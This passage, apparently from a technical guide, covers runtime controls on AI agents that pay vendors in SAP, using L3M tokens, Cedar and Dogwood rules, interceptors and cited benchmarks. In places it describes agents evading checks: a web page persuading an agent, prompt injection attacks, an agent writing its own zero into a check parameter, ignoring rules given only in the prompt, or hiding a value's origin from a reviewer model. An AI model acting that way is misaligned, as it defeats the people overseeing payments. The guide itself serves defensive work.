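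A history check lets an agent hold both powers and monitors how it combines them. The alternative is to make the combination impossible from the start. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a detailed version of this second approach, a runtime for agents that write software. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about the code.

Under L3M's separation rule, no party that can author an effect may also authorize it, and no process that can read private data may also send it. A human gives the first agent a grant, which lists its powers. When an agent starts, the runtime creates one token for each power in its grant, such as writing in a certain directory or contacting a certain host. Every operation requires the matching token, so an agent without the network token can't make a network call, even if a web page persuades it to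 try. An agent may start other agents and give them grants no broader than its own, but it can't expand its own grant. Eisenach and colleagues have machine-checked proofs of these limits on grants for the records that agents can write, but they argue rather than prove that all the parts work together safely.

In L3M, agents may edit a build file, but only a human can approve it for use. The approval is a hash of the bytes the human read, so any later edit cancels it. Under the same rule for payments, Ben's approval would cover V-204's account number, the amount and the invoice. If the account changed between his approval and the payment run, the approval would no longer match and the payment would stop. History checks would otherwise have to run twice to catch such a change.

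L3M also uses one model to review another. By default, if the runtime can't undo a call and no token restricts the call's reach in advance, the call goes to a reviewer that has no tools. The reviewer is a smaller model, or the agent's own model if the user hasn't set up a smaller one. It gives a verdict and may suggest a safer way to do the work, and the agent can defend its choice. If they still disagree, a human decides. An unattended session rejects the call unless someone has set the session to approve such calls.

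Eisenach and colleagues don't treat this review as a security boundary, because the agent writes its own reason for the call and may leave out where a value came from. In Ana's case, that value would be the bank account number. In their design, the tokens set the limits even if both models are wrong. This applies the reply about separate permissions.

For a payment agent, the closest equivalent would be a token that lists the accounts it may pay. A company could list only independently confirmed accounts and let the agent pay them without further review. The check on 10 March would find that V-204's new account isn't on the list, without needing a record of who changed the vendor's details or when. The people who maintain the list would have to make sure each account is confirmed, and they must not take instructions from the agent.

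| | Checking history | Dividing powers in advance |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs at the moment of payment | A complete record of earlier events and who caused them | Only the agent's current token |
| If a bank change went unrecorded | It may pass the payment | It still refuses an unlisted account |
| An agent that maintains one vendor and pays another | Allowed | Refused, unless the tokens name individual vendors |
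| A person who controls both agents | Detected, if the log names the person | Not detected |

The last row is the main reason to keep both. Ana could use one agent to maintain vendors and another to pay them, each with a properly limited token, and only the record of who gave the instructions would connect the two agents.

L3M also depends on somebody choosing sensible grants. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that a human may give one agent both a project's private source code and unrestricted network access, and that L3M will not prevent this. A user who delegates both vendor maintenance and payments to one agent makes the same mistake in an ERP system, and the proofs about grants would still hold. The company needs the rule library to know that one agent should not have both powers.

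## From a library entry to a decision on each call

A company that lets one agent both maintain vendors and pay them needs a rule that can hold a single payment. The library entry for this conflict describes the risk and lists the conflicting functions, but the company has to add everything else.

### The conversion

The steps below use the V-204 case.

1. Choose the entry. The company runs the rule library on the agent's own rights and picks out the risks whose two sides the agent holds. It leaves aside entries with no shared record, such as user administration combined with payments. For Ana's agent, this leaves vendor maintenance combined with payments.
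2. Collapse the generated combinations into two sets of tools, one for each function, using the mapping. One set contains change_vendor_bank. The other contains pay_vendor and a second invented tool, run_payments, which executes a payment proposal covering many vendors.
3. Name the record that joins the two sides. For V-204 it is the vendor number. If the company's ERP systems number their vendors separately, it is the system and the number together.
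4. Select the material fields. The bank account counts and the telephone number does not. A company that still mails checks should add the postal address.
5. Set the window. For bank changes it stays open until someone other than the duty-holder confirms the new account with the vendor.
6. Choose the outcome. Approval suits V-204 because Ben can telephone the vendor and settle the doubt. Refusal suits a call that never has a good reason, such as an agent confirming its own bank change. Logging is enough if someone can still undo the action before it does harm, as with a draft purchase order.
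7. Name an owner and write a test. The risk owner in the library is the natural choice, because that person already answers for the damage. The test needs at least one call that the rule must stop and one that it must allow, and the company repeats it whenever a tool, the mapping or the rule changes.

Most of the work is in steps 3 to 5, because the library has nothing to copy for them. Step 2 takes little effort, although it looks the hardest.

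### Why 98,532 rules become one test

Within one system, the P086 example from SAP expands into 32,844 rules of the form "the user can perform *a* and *b* and *c*", and satisfying any of them is a conflict. The same condition can be written in factored form:

⋁ (*a*ᵢ ∧ *b*ⱼ ∧ *c*ₖ) = (*a*₁ ∨ … ∨ *a*₂₁) ∧ (*b*₁ ∨ … ∨ *b*₄₆) ∧ (*c*₁ ∨ … ∨ *c*₃₄)

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The right side has only 101 actions, in three sets, because it factors the left side, just as 2×3 + 2×5 factors into 2×(3 + 5). With three SAP systems, the left side grows to 98,532 terms and the right side to at most 303 actions. The test is still whether the same duty-holder takes an action from each set on the same record.

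The sets shrink again because an agent calls tools instead of opening transactions. If it has two tools for paying vendors, the payment set has two members, however many payment transactions SAP offers to human users. For past events, the check can read SAP's change log and doesn't need a list.

The expanded form is still useful for access reports, because it can show the exact pair of transactions that a user should lose. The two forms are equivalent only if each permission belongs to a single action. If a company has switched off combinations by hand, it has to add those exceptions to the factored rule.

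### A service that can run the rule

One service that can host such a rule is Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which AWS made generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). An agent sends its tool calls through a gateway, and a policy engine outside the agent allows or denies each one. The gateway can stand in front of a company's own MCP servers. Calls that SAP's agents make inside SAP's platform would not pass through it, so it suits agents that a company builds or buys elsewhere.

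The company writes its rules in Cedar, an open-source language with two kinds of rule, permit and forbid. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a call passes if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. If no rule matches, the engine denies the call, so agents can't use a tool that nobody has mapped.

The 98,532 rules would not fit in this service as individual policies. AWS's *Limitations* lists a maximum of 1,000 policies per engine and 200 KB for all the policies on one gateway, which would leave about two bytes per rule.

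Cedar judges each call without regard to earlier ones. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to the agent's past calls. In Dogwood, the vendor rule is almost a transcription of the did-do test:

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Erp___pay_vendor",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h
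    AgentCore::Action::"Erp___change_vendor_bank"::request{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.vendor: context.input.vendor
    }
};
```

The rule forbids a payment if the agent asked to change the same vendor's bank details in the previous 24 hours. The line with input.vendor is the join, which matches the payment to the earlier request by vendor. The rule checks for requests, not completed changes, so it also catches a bank change that is still in progress. "Erp" is an invented name under which the gateway offers the tools, and the gateway's ARN is its AWS identifier.

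This rule would allow the payment to V-204 on 10 March because the bank change is seven days old and the window is limited to 24 hours, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. The history also covers only one session. The caller supplies the session's identifier, so an agent that starts a new session starts with an empty history. According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a republished tutorial by AWS staff, the service also keeps a separate history for each end user. An agent that changed V-204's bank account while acting for Ana and paid V-204 while acting for Ben would therefore pass the check even if it did both within 24 hours.

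Even with a longer window, the service would miss a bank change that Ana typed into SAP herself, because it records only calls that pass through its gateway. Dogwood's history is useful for an agent that changes bank details and makes the payment within one task, but the rule needs SAP's records for anything slower.

### The rule and the facts it needs

A Cedar rule cannot look up data. AWS lets a company do this with an interceptor, the company's own code that runs before the policy engine evaluates a call. It can fetch data from anywhere and add it to the call's arguments. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) gives the example of an insurer's agent. The insurer wants to keep users in the EU away from individual claim records, but the call doesn't include the user's location. The interceptor adds it, and a Cedar rule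 then determines whether the call is allowed.

For a payment, the interceptor has to collect four kinds of fact:

| Fact | Where it comes from | What it shows for V-204 on 10 March |
|---|---|---|
| The account that will receive the money | The payment instruction or proposal | The new account |
| Past events on the vendor, with the changed fields | SAP's change log | The agent replaced the bank account on 3 March |
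| The delegation behind both events | The caller's token, the agent directory and the company's list of owners | Ana gave both instructions |
| Confirmations of the account | A record that neither Ana nor the agent can edit | None |

The third row depends on how the caller logs in to the gateway. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that a rule can read details from a caller's OAuth token, but that an AWS identity carries no such details. A company that needs to know the delegating person should use OAuth tokens that identify that person.

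For each payee in the call, the interceptor then checks whether anyone independent has confirmed the account that will receive the money. If not, it finds the event that introduced the account and compares the duty-holders of that event with those of the payment. If the two sets overlap, or if either is empty, it counts one open bank change. It passes the total to the rule as open_bank_changes. If it cannot complete the search, it passes no number.

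This is the rule in Cedar:

```
permit (
    principal,
    action in [
        AgentCore::Action::"Erp___change_vendor_address",
        AgentCore::Action::"Erp___change_vendor_bank",
        AgentCore::Action::"Erp___pay_vendor",
        AgentCore::Action::"Erp___run_payments"
    ],
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
);

forbid (
    principal,
    action in [
        AgentCore::Action::"Erp___pay_vendor",
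        AgentCore::Action::"Erp___run_payments"
    ],
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
)
unless {
    (context.input has step && context.input.step == "propose") ||
    (context.input has open_bank_changes &&
     context.input.open_bank_changes == 0)
};
```

The agent may use these four tools and may prepare any payment. It may execute a payment, or a run of payments, only if the company has checked every payee and found that any account introduced by someone behind the payment has been confirmed by someone else.

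The word "has" tests whether a value is present. Cedar skips any rule that produces an error, so if a forbid rule read a missing number directly, Cedar could skip it and let the payment through. As written, a missing number leads to a refusal. A call that omits the step counts as an execution, which is the safer assumption.

The gateway takes the values a rule may use from the parameters each tool declares, so both payment tools must declare open_bank_changes. The agent could then fill in a zero itself, so the interceptor has to overwrite the value on every call, or delete it if the search failed. The payment tools should ignore the value.

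#### How much of the rule is in the lookup

The Cedar rule is short because the interceptor compares the two sets of duty-holders and passes the rule a number. AWS's documentation gives strings, integers, Booleans and decimal numbers as the types a tool parameter can have in a rule, but not lists, so the sets themselves would not fit.

An interceptor needs its own logging, and each change to it is a software release, whereas the policy engine records each decision automatically and an administrator can change a Cedar rule without redeploying software. A risk owner who reads only the Cedar text also won't see who counts as the same party. The company should treat the interceptor as part of the rule, with the same owner and tests, and have it log the event and the duty-holders behind each count.

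In return, a company that writes the rule in plain Cedar can use Cedar's automated reasoning tools to check whether any combination of its policies lets an execution through without a count of zero. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that policies with Dogwood's history conditions can no longer go through those tools. The analysis doesn't show whether the count is right. The count is right only if the history is complete, is protected from editing, includes changes still in progress and arrives before the call times out.

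### Five calls

The calls in this trace are invented. Ana's agent makes the first two on 3 March. The other three are alternative calls it could make on 10 March.

| Call | open_bank_changes | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Change V-204's postal address | Not needed | Allow |
| Change V-204's bank details | Not needed | Allow |
| Pay vendor V-311 EUR 12,000 | 0 | Allow |
| Pay V-204 EUR 48,000 | 1 | Deny, and ask Ben |
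| Execute a payment run of 600 vendors, including V-204 | 1 | Deny until V-204 is out of the run |

The address change passes because it cannot redirect an electronic payment.

The bank change passes too, although it is the dangerous half of the pair. Holding it instead of the payment would keep a false account out of the vendor record, but Ben would have to confirm every bank change, including those for vendors the company may not pay for months. Holding the payment focuses his work on accounts that are about to receive money, but it leaves a false account in the record, where a colleague may use it for a payment that never passes through the gateway.

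V-311 passes because the agent never touched its bank details.

The policy engine can return only allow or deny, so the approval for V-204 has to happen outside it. The denial triggers a workflow that sends Ben the vendor, the old and new account numbers and the date of the change. Ben telephones V-204 on a number that the company had on file before 3 March. If the vendor confirms the account, Ben records this and the agent repeats the call. The interceptor now counts zero, so the payment goes out with the rule still in force.

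#### Stopping a run or removing one line

The last call is the hardest, because denying it over one doubtful payment also stops 599 that nobody doubts. With the earlier figures of thirty bank changes and two thousand paid vendors a month, a random run of 600 vendors would include nine of the thirty on average, so almost every run would stop unless Ben had already confirmed those accounts. Vendors would wait for their money, the company would lose early-payment discounts, and somebody in accounts payable would soon ask for the rule to be switched off.

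It is therefore better to remove V-204 from the run and pay the rest. The interceptor can write the held vendors to a list that the agent can read. The agent then takes V-204 out of the proposal and resubmits the run, and the interceptor tests the edited proposal from the beginning. If the agent removes the wrong vendor, the rule denies the second call too. This is cleaner than having the interceptor rewrite the call itself, because a program that edits payments while checking them is hard to audit, and the agent would report 600 payments when the company had made 599. Anyone who approved the run's total should receive the new one.

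Some findings justify stopping the whole run. If the search failed, the company doesn't know which lines are safe. If several vendors in the run have the same new bank account, someone may have attacked the vendor file, and even the lines that look clean should be checked again. The company can also set a limit, for example stopping any run with more than twenty held vendors until a person reviews it.

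### Controls the ERP system already applies

SAP can already stop individual transactions, and a company should look at these controls before it writes a new rule.

A release strategy is SAP's approval procedure for purchasing documents. The company defines conditions, such as an order value above EUR 10,000, and SAP doesn't send a matching order to the vendor until the named approvers release it. A runtime rule that requires approval of the same orders adds nothing and can do harm, because each approver may assume that the other has checked the order properly. The vendor rule is still needed, because an approver who releases an order to V-204 in February cannot know about a bank change in March.

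Dual control of sensitive fields comes much closer. A company can mark a vendor's bank details as sensitive. When someone changes them, SAP blocks payments to that vendor until a second user confirms the change. The block covers all the vendor's payments, including manual ones, so it also applies when a colleague pays V-204 outside the gateway, a case the runtime rule misses.

If dual control is active and only Ben can confirm, the rule for V-204 looks like a duplicate, because SAP blocks the payment on 10 March whatever the agent does. Dual control compares user accounts, however, so giving an agent its own account, as SAP now requires, can weaken the control. When the agent works under Ana's login, SAP treats the change as hers and refuses her confirmation. When the agent changes the bank details from its own account, Ana can confirm them as a second user if she has permission to confirm.

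The company could restrict the right to confirm to people who never delegate vendor changes to agents, in which case it needs no runtime rule for this pair. Otherwise it should keep the rule and have the interceptor read SAP's confirmation and accept it only if the confirmer is not one of the change's duty-holders. Ben then needs to make only one telephone call to satisfy both controls.

More generally, a company can check whether a new rule duplicates the ERP system's controls by looking for transactions from last year that the rule would have stopped but the ERP system let through. If there are none, the rule is probably unnecessary, unless it covers an agent that will soon do work people used to do. In that case, last year's data is weak evidence of how well the ERP system's controls will handle the agent.

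### What should stay with the access check

The access check should continue to decide several matters even if the runtime check works well:

- Conflicts without a shared record, and single powers such as Debug Replace.
- Conflicts the agent doesn't need. If Ana's agent only ever updates vendor records, the company should withhold payment rights and save itself the rule.
- Power over the check itself. No agent that pays vendors should be able to edit the policies, the mapping, the interceptor or the record of confirmations.

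The access check is not redundant for the remaining conflicts, even though it flags thousands of harmless combinations while the runtime rule evaluates the payment itself. The gateway checks only the calls that go through it, whereas a missing authorization stops the agent on every route, including any that nobody has mapped. If a fault makes the interceptor always return zero, an agent without payment rights still cannot pay anyone.

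The access check, in turn, cannot tell V-204 from V-311.

| | Access check | ERP workflow | Runtime check |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | When someone grants or reviews access | When a document or record meets a set condition | Before a tool call executes |
| What it compares | A user's rights with the rule library | Amounts, document types or changed fields with the company's settings | The call with past events on the same record and the people behind them |
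| What it covers | Every user and route in the connected systems | Transactions inside the ERP system | Calls through the gateway |
| What it can miss in Ana's case | Which vendor the agent pays | That Ana and her agent are one party | A payment that a colleague enters by hand |

#### SAP's next governance product

SAP is moving its governance software closer to transactions. SAP GRC for SAP HANA, the successor to Access Control 12.0 and two related products, runs on SAP's HANA database. ERP Today reports that it analyses access, risks and controls using current system data, whereas earlier versions relied on batch reports. Companies can embed it in S/4HANA or run it on a separate hub.

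Two planned features would help with agents. Maeder (2025), in *SAP GRC for SAP S/4HANA Cloud Private Edition*, lists the directory in SAP Cloud Identity Services as a source of users. That directory also includes SAP's agents, so the access analysis could in principle cover them. Maeder also lists a simulation that shows the effect of a changed rule set before anyone uploads it.

With fresher data, a company would discover changes in access sooner. But the features Maeder lists for Access Control cover requesting, granting, analysing and reviewing access, and none of them blocks an individual payment to a particular vendor. A company that wants to block such payments still needs to run the rule somewhere else.

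SAP first planned the release for the first quarter of 2026. In April, ERP Today described it as available only to early adopters, with general availability expected in the third quarter. Because the date has already slipped once, customers should confirm the status with SAP before they plan around the end of version 12.0 maintenance in 2027.

### Trial operation

A new rule should run for a while without blocking anything. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a way to do this, in which the engine evaluates the rule on real calls and records the result, but only active rules determine the decision. The most useful figure is the number of decision flips, which are calls whose decision would have changed if the rule had been active. When the owner is satisfied, an administrator changes one setting and the rule takes effect within seconds.

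AWS treats a steady zero as a sign that a rule will not block current traffic. For a segregation-of-duties rule, a steady zero could mean that the agent never paid a vendor whose account it had changed, or that the interceptor looked in the wrong table and always returned zero. The company can find out which by running the five calls above in a copy of its system, where the fourth and fifth must produce a denial.

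Testing against known cases also catches rules that don't match their descriptions. The AWS tutorial that HKU SPACE AI Hub republished describes a rule that lets a banking agent trade only in a portfolio that an earlier lookup returned for the client. The printed rule compares the client's profile number but not the portfolio, so it would allow a trade that combines the right profile with another client's portfolio. The tutorial's list of expected results marks such a trade as denied, so running that case would have exposed the mistake.

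AWS suggests collecting days or weeks of traffic to tune content filters. Bank changes are rarer than chat messages, so a trial of the vendor rule should last at least two months and include several payment runs and a month-end close. The rule offers no protection during the trial, so someone should read each day's flips before the payment file goes to the bank and telephone the vendor in doubtful cases. Ben's answers also show how many of the payment holds were justified.

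The interceptor runs on live calls from the first day, because LOG_ONLY mode applies only to policies. If it is slow or crashes, it can delay or break payments that the rule would not have affected. The company should test it under load first, preferably with a full payment run, since a run with 600 vendors requires 600 searches of the change log.

A company can also put the entire engine into LOG_ONLY mode when connecting it to a gateway. This setting overrides the mode of every rule. The policy list could then mislead an administrator by showing the vendor rule as active while the gateway allowed the payment to V-204. At the end of the trial, the company should check both the gateway's setting and the rule's, then use a test vendor to attempt a one-cent payment that the rule must deny.

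## How accurate such checks are

A one-cent test payment shows that the vendor rule can refuse a call, but not how often the rule will wrongly hold or pass a payment. Even an accurate rule is of little use if it is written only into the agent's instructions, because the agent can ignore it.

Researchers have tested separation rules on the purchasing records of human employees, and enforcement on agents in simulated workplaces. No published study appears to have run an ERP rule library against transactions proposed by agents, so the evidence on the vendor rule is indirect.

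### Separation rules on a real purchasing log

The *BPI Challenge 2019* log covers about a year of purchasing at a large coatings and paint company that operates from the Netherlands. It contains 1.6 million events for 251,734 order items (single lines of purchase orders).

In *Balancing Efficiency and Risk in Procure to Pay*, Porter, Masse and colleagues (2019) searched procure-to-pay data for items where the same person created the order line and recorded at least one goods receipt for it. They found 3,384 among 196,881 completed items, or 1.7%. These were worth EUR 61.4 million, 8.6% of the total value, so the average flagged item was worth about five times as much as the average completed one.

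A live version of this rule would have stopped about a dozen receipts per working day, which a large company could review. But the conflicts were concentrated in a few kinds of purchase. The rule flagged 0.8% of standard items, 49% of services, and 79% of items in the workforce services category. Services made up 1.3% of completed items but 37% of flagged ones.

A likely reason is that a consultant's work doesn't pass through a warehouse, so the manager who ordered it is often the only person who can confirm it was done. Applying the rule unchanged to agents would block about half of a company's service purchases. A separate rule for services would work better if it required someone else to approve the service entry sheet, which records the work done.

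#### How many of the flags were harmless

Porter and colleagues counted only human users, so none of the 3,384 cases are due to system accounts. But leaving those accounts out can hide conflicts. At this company, an account called batch_06 typically turned approved service entry sheets into goods receipts. If the person who ordered the work also approved the sheet, the receipt would appear under batch_06, and the count would miss the conflict.

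The log also has no user for 4% of the events that clear an invoice, or 7% by value. A company that held every such payment would probably hold more payments for missing names than for real conflicts.

Porter and colleagues did not measure how many of the flagged cases were harmless, which would be hard to determine from the log alone. For one vendor, they found invoices that someone had cancelled more than 120 days after clearing them, followed within minutes by a new invoice and a new clearing. They suspect these were price or quantity corrections, which may be harmless, but the system recorded no reason for the cancellations.

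Only 44 people ever combined the two duties, so the company could ask them. It could also investigate a random sample of flagged items to estimate the rate of false alarms. Misses are harder to estimate because they are scattered among the unflagged items, so the company needs planted test cases for those.

*ERP-RiskBench* (2026) labels 3.8% of the items in the same log as risky. Its rules flag amounts that don't match across order, delivery and invoice, and steps out of sequence, such as clearing an invoice before the goods arrive. The rules don't check who performed each step, so the 3.8% is not a second estimate of the conflict rate. A high score against these labels would show that a detector reproduces the rules' results, not that it finds fraud.

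#### Apparent violations that disappear on inspection

Jans, Lybaert and colleagues, in *Business Process Mining for Internal Fraud Risk Reduction*, studied purchasing at one of Europe's 20 largest financial institutions. They took a random sample of 10,000 SAP order lines from 402,108 that had led to an invoice in 2007. One employee had signed orders 1,512 times and released orders 1,733 times. This is a breach only if the employee signed and released the same order, a point also made in Compact.

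Under the paper's three separation rules, one person may not both sign and release an order, both release the order and enter its goods receipt, or both enter the goods receipt and the invoice. The paper doesn't report how many lines broke these rules, but a related test suggests how easily a log can be misread. In three lines, a goods receipt seemed to follow a signature without the required release. All three were harmless because SAP had recorded a release earlier. The later signature probably belonged to another line of the same order, since people sign and release whole orders.

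Jans and colleagues also explain why the checks have to be pairwise. Suppose an employee releases an order, someone changes it, and the same employee then signs the changed version. This is acceptable as long as another person gives the release that follows. A rule that collected everyone who had ever signed or released the order would raise a false alarm. Likewise, if Ben changed vendor V-204's bank details two years ago, he can still confirm the change that Ana's agent made on 3 March.

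In *Process Mining of Event Logs*, Chiu and Jans analysed every case in a real log instead of a sample. They tested for separation violations and examined whether the same employees were involved in several possible control violations. A reviewer without time to check every flag could start with those employees, or with agents that show the same pattern.

### Rules that depend on facts the model cannot see

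Suppose a company tells Ana's agent never to pay a vendor whose bank account Ana has changed unless the change was independently confirmed. In a new session on 10 March, the agent can interpret the rule correctly and still break it, because its context doesn't show who changed the account.

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, tested this kind of failure with email and file-sharing tools. In one case, a user asks the agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a harmless-looking "Team Reference Sheet" that the company restricts to its personnel department and management. The agent can't tell, because the tools return file names and contents but not restrictions.

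The benchmark has 60 cases in which the obvious action breaks a rule and 60 similar cases in which it doesn't. Wu and Gong ran five models on all 120 and reviewed all 600 runs by hand. With no rules in the prompt, the agents broke company policy in 286 of the 300 runs where the obvious action breaks a rule (95.3%). In a second set of runs, Wu and Gong added the company's general rules to the prompt but still withheld the facts about individual people and files. Violations fell to 122 of 300 (40.7%), ranging from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano.

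They then applied two checks to the runs without rules. One was a simple filter that searches outgoing content for words such as "salary" and for amounts of money. The other, called Sentinel, uses a graph of the company's people, documents and projects. It applies each proposed action to a temporary copy of the graph and tests seven conditions, for example that a document restricted to the personnel department does not reach anyone outside it. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user to clarify.

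The table counts violations in all 600 runs, including the few that agents committed in cases designed to be safe.

| What limits the agent | Violations that remained |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 304 |
| General rules in the prompt | 139 |
| A filter on outgoing content | 182 |
| A check with company records | 37 |

The check with company records classified 93.0% of the runs correctly and stopped five legitimate ones. The content filter also stopped five legitimate runs, but it missed most violations because the visible text contained no sign of them.

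These numbers are probably more extreme than a company would see. The agents had instructions to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which Wu and Gong think increased the violations. Sentinel had complete records by design, and the same people wrote the cases and the seven conditions. Wu and Gong also tested Sentinel on completed runs, so the experiment doesn't measure what an agent does after a refusal, such as trying another tool.

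In 10 of the 37 misses, Sentinel asked for clarification instead of blocking. Wu and Gong count these as misses because the user could tell the agent to continue. Asking Ana about V-204 would have the same weakness.

#### Violations that build up over several steps

In one of the eight categories, which resembles segregation of duties, the agent reads a document meant for a partner company, then a confidential financial report, and then emails the partner a summary of both. Each step looks harmless on its own. The agents committed the violation in 34 of 35 runs. Sentinel's misses on the risky cases were concentrated in this category and in cases about deleting or forwarding important messages. These violations happened within one session, but a payment check has to keep its history for longer than that.

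#### Missing records

Wu and Gong also deleted random entries from Sentinel's records, running 50 trials at each deletion level. They used violations that Sentinel could detect completely with full records.

| Share of entries kept | Violations detected, on average |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 86.8% |
| 70% | 68.9% |
| 50% | 51.6% |
| 0% | 20.0% |

Detection never fell to zero, because some conditions depend on where the session started, not on the deleted entries. Some entries mattered much more than others. Removing only the most connected external contact cut detection by 23.3%.

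False alarms stayed at zero throughout. Incomplete records would make such a check stop fewer actions, so a company that judged the check by the number of complaints would not notice the gaps.

The vendor rule avoids part of this problem because it holds a payment to an unconfirmed account even if the bank change is missing from the log. The missing entry then causes extra work for Ben instead of a missed conflict. A false entry in the list of confirmed accounts would still let the payment through.

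### Fixed limits on tool calls

A program outside the model can enforce a limit every time if the facts it needs are available. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules. For one task, the rules might let an agent read the latest 20 emails and send messages only to Alice. The system blocks any call that no rule covers.

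A language model writes the rules for each task and can propose changes as the agent learns more. A separate program, a solver, then checks whether a proposed change would permit any call that the current rules forbid. If so, the change needs approval; otherwise, it takes effect immediately. In the tests, only 6% of changes needed approval, so a person could realistically review them.

Shi and colleagues measured how often instructions planted in an agent's data led it to carry out an attacker's task. The rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark whose simulated tasks include banking, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. They report that the agents completed legitimate tasks at about the same rate as before. These results assume a careless user who approves every change to the rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion of them on AgentDojo,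 the attack rate fell to zero.

Progent would not have stopped the payment to V-204, because if Ana asks her agent to pay the vendor's invoice, the rules written for that task would allow the agent to pay EUR 48,000 to V-204. The experiments did not test conflicts between two legitimate actions. But Progent also supports fixed rules that it applies before the task's rules and that the model cannot override. A company using such a system should include its separation rules among these fixed rules, together with the lookup of who changed the account.

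Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust removed these failures. This is another reason to have a person classify each write tool.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) found that agents did not reliably follow instructions to seek approval. A separate gate, combined with an operating-system sandbox, cut unauthorized actions but wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. At that rate, a company making 2,000 payments a month would wrongly hold 222 of them. A vendor rule would probably wrongly hold far fewer, because it checks only one pair of duties, not everything an agent does. The company can measure its own rate during the log-only trial.

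### Letting a model translate the library

Converting several hundred library entries by hand is slow, so a company may want a language model to convert the whole library into policy code. Two studies from 2026 measured how well models translate written access rules, such as which staff may read or change certain records.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, translated 372 statements into Rego, the language of the widely used policy engine Open Policy Agent. A single prompt produced a fully correct policy for 15.3% of them. In most of the failures, the model returned no code. A pipeline that extracted the parts of each rule, wrote the code, and repaired it after automatic tests reached 50.3%. On the 77 statements where both methods produced code, the single prompt succeeded on 74.0% and the pipeline on 90.9%.

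Here, "correct" means that the code compiles, satisfies a style checker and passes generated tests. Code that does all this may still not mean the same thing as the statement. The pipeline derives the code and its tests from the same extracted parts, so an extraction error can make both wrong in the same way. For this reason, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to separate code generation from test generation.

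Prohibitions were a particular weakness. Of eight statements that forbade something, the single prompt turned three into working prohibitions, and the pipeline turned seven. The sample is small, but the error is dangerous. The faulty code typically set the default answer to "no" without a rule forbidding the action, so it compiled but would not stop an action that another rule allowed. In the Cedar policy for Ana's agent, the same mistake would keep the permit rule for the four tools and drop the forbid rule. The engine would accept that policy and allow the payment to V-204.

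In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) only ask the model to fill in a form for each sentence, recording who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. An ordinary program then turns the form into a policy. The resulting rules matched the meaning of 95.7% of the 714 sentences and contained errors for the other 31. This figure is not directly comparable to Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's 50.3%, which counts every statement their pipeline rejected as a failure.

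Habib and colleagues then have the system write each rule back into English and ask a model whether the original sentence states that rule. This check and a few simple automatic ones flagged 10.5% of the sentences for human review, including 26 of the 31 with errors. About two thirds of the flagged sentences had no errors. The checks missed the other five sentences with errors, 0.7% of the total.

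For a library of 240 risks, about the size of Saviynt's for S/4HANA, these rates would mean around 10 wrong rules and 25 flagged rules to read. One or two of the wrong rules would not be flagged. That would compare well with writing 240 rules by hand, but separation rules are harder than the sentences in these studies, for two reasons.

First, a separation rule connects two actions, while the forms in both studies describe one action at a time. The earlier action has to go into the condition, and conditions are easily lost. Habib and colleagues export their rules to a policy language that can't express conditions, so the conditions are kept only as comments. A stricter version of the export leaves out every permission that has a condition. For the vendor rule, the first version would let Ana's agent make every payment, and the stricter one would let it make none.

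The second reason is that a library entry lacks the join, the material fields and the window, so a model could translate it faithfully and still produce a rule that is useless for a single payment. If the model added the missing parts correctly, the back-translation check might flag them because they aren't in the original sentence.

A company that wants to use a model should therefore have the risk owner write the complete rule in plain language first. The model can then translate that text into code, and the check can compare the code with the complete rule. Someone who has not seen the model's code should write the test calls.

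## Mitigating controls, exceptions and emergency access

Even a correct rule for vendor payments will sometimes hold a payment that a manager has already decided to allow. Companies accept some segregation-of-duties conflicts for good reasons and record these exceptions in a form designed for employees. Before turning on a runtime check, a company has to decide which exceptions also cover agents, and on what conditions.

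### The record of a tolerated conflict

SAP's Access Control training lesson *Mitigating Risks* describes mitigation as a last resort, used only if a company can't remove the conflict by taking access away. One practical reason, according to Frank Rambo's article in Mastering SAP, is that a company can run only a limited number of control reports carefully and at a reasonable cost. Mitigating controls can be preventive, reducing the likelihood or impact of misuse, or detective, alerting someone afterwards. The monthly review of bank changes that might let Ana keep both duties is a detective control.

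SAP stores the control in a catalogue, along with the risks it covers, an approver, a monitor and the reports the monitor has to run. A second record assigns the control to a user or a role. The table shows the fields SAP lists for a role assignment, with invented values for a role that Ana holds.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Access risk | Maintain vendors and process payments |
| Control | Monthly review of changed bank accounts |
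| Monitor | Ben |
| Valid from | 1 January |
| Valid to | 31 December |
| Status | Active |
| System | Finance system |

The form has no field for an amount, a vendor or a transaction. In SAP's cloud product, assigning a mitigating control to a user isn't tied to one application, according to SAP's *Mitigation Control Assignments on User Level Not Tied to an Application*. A company that meant to accept a conflict in one system should check whether the same assignment also hides it in another.

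In SAP's *Owners and Groups*, the risk owner commonly approves violations of the risk, the mitigation approver approves changes to the mitigating control and its assignments, and the monitor watches the activity. But a new assignment goes to the approver only if the company has configured a workflow for it, and a "mass mitigation" option assigns controls to many conflicts at once.

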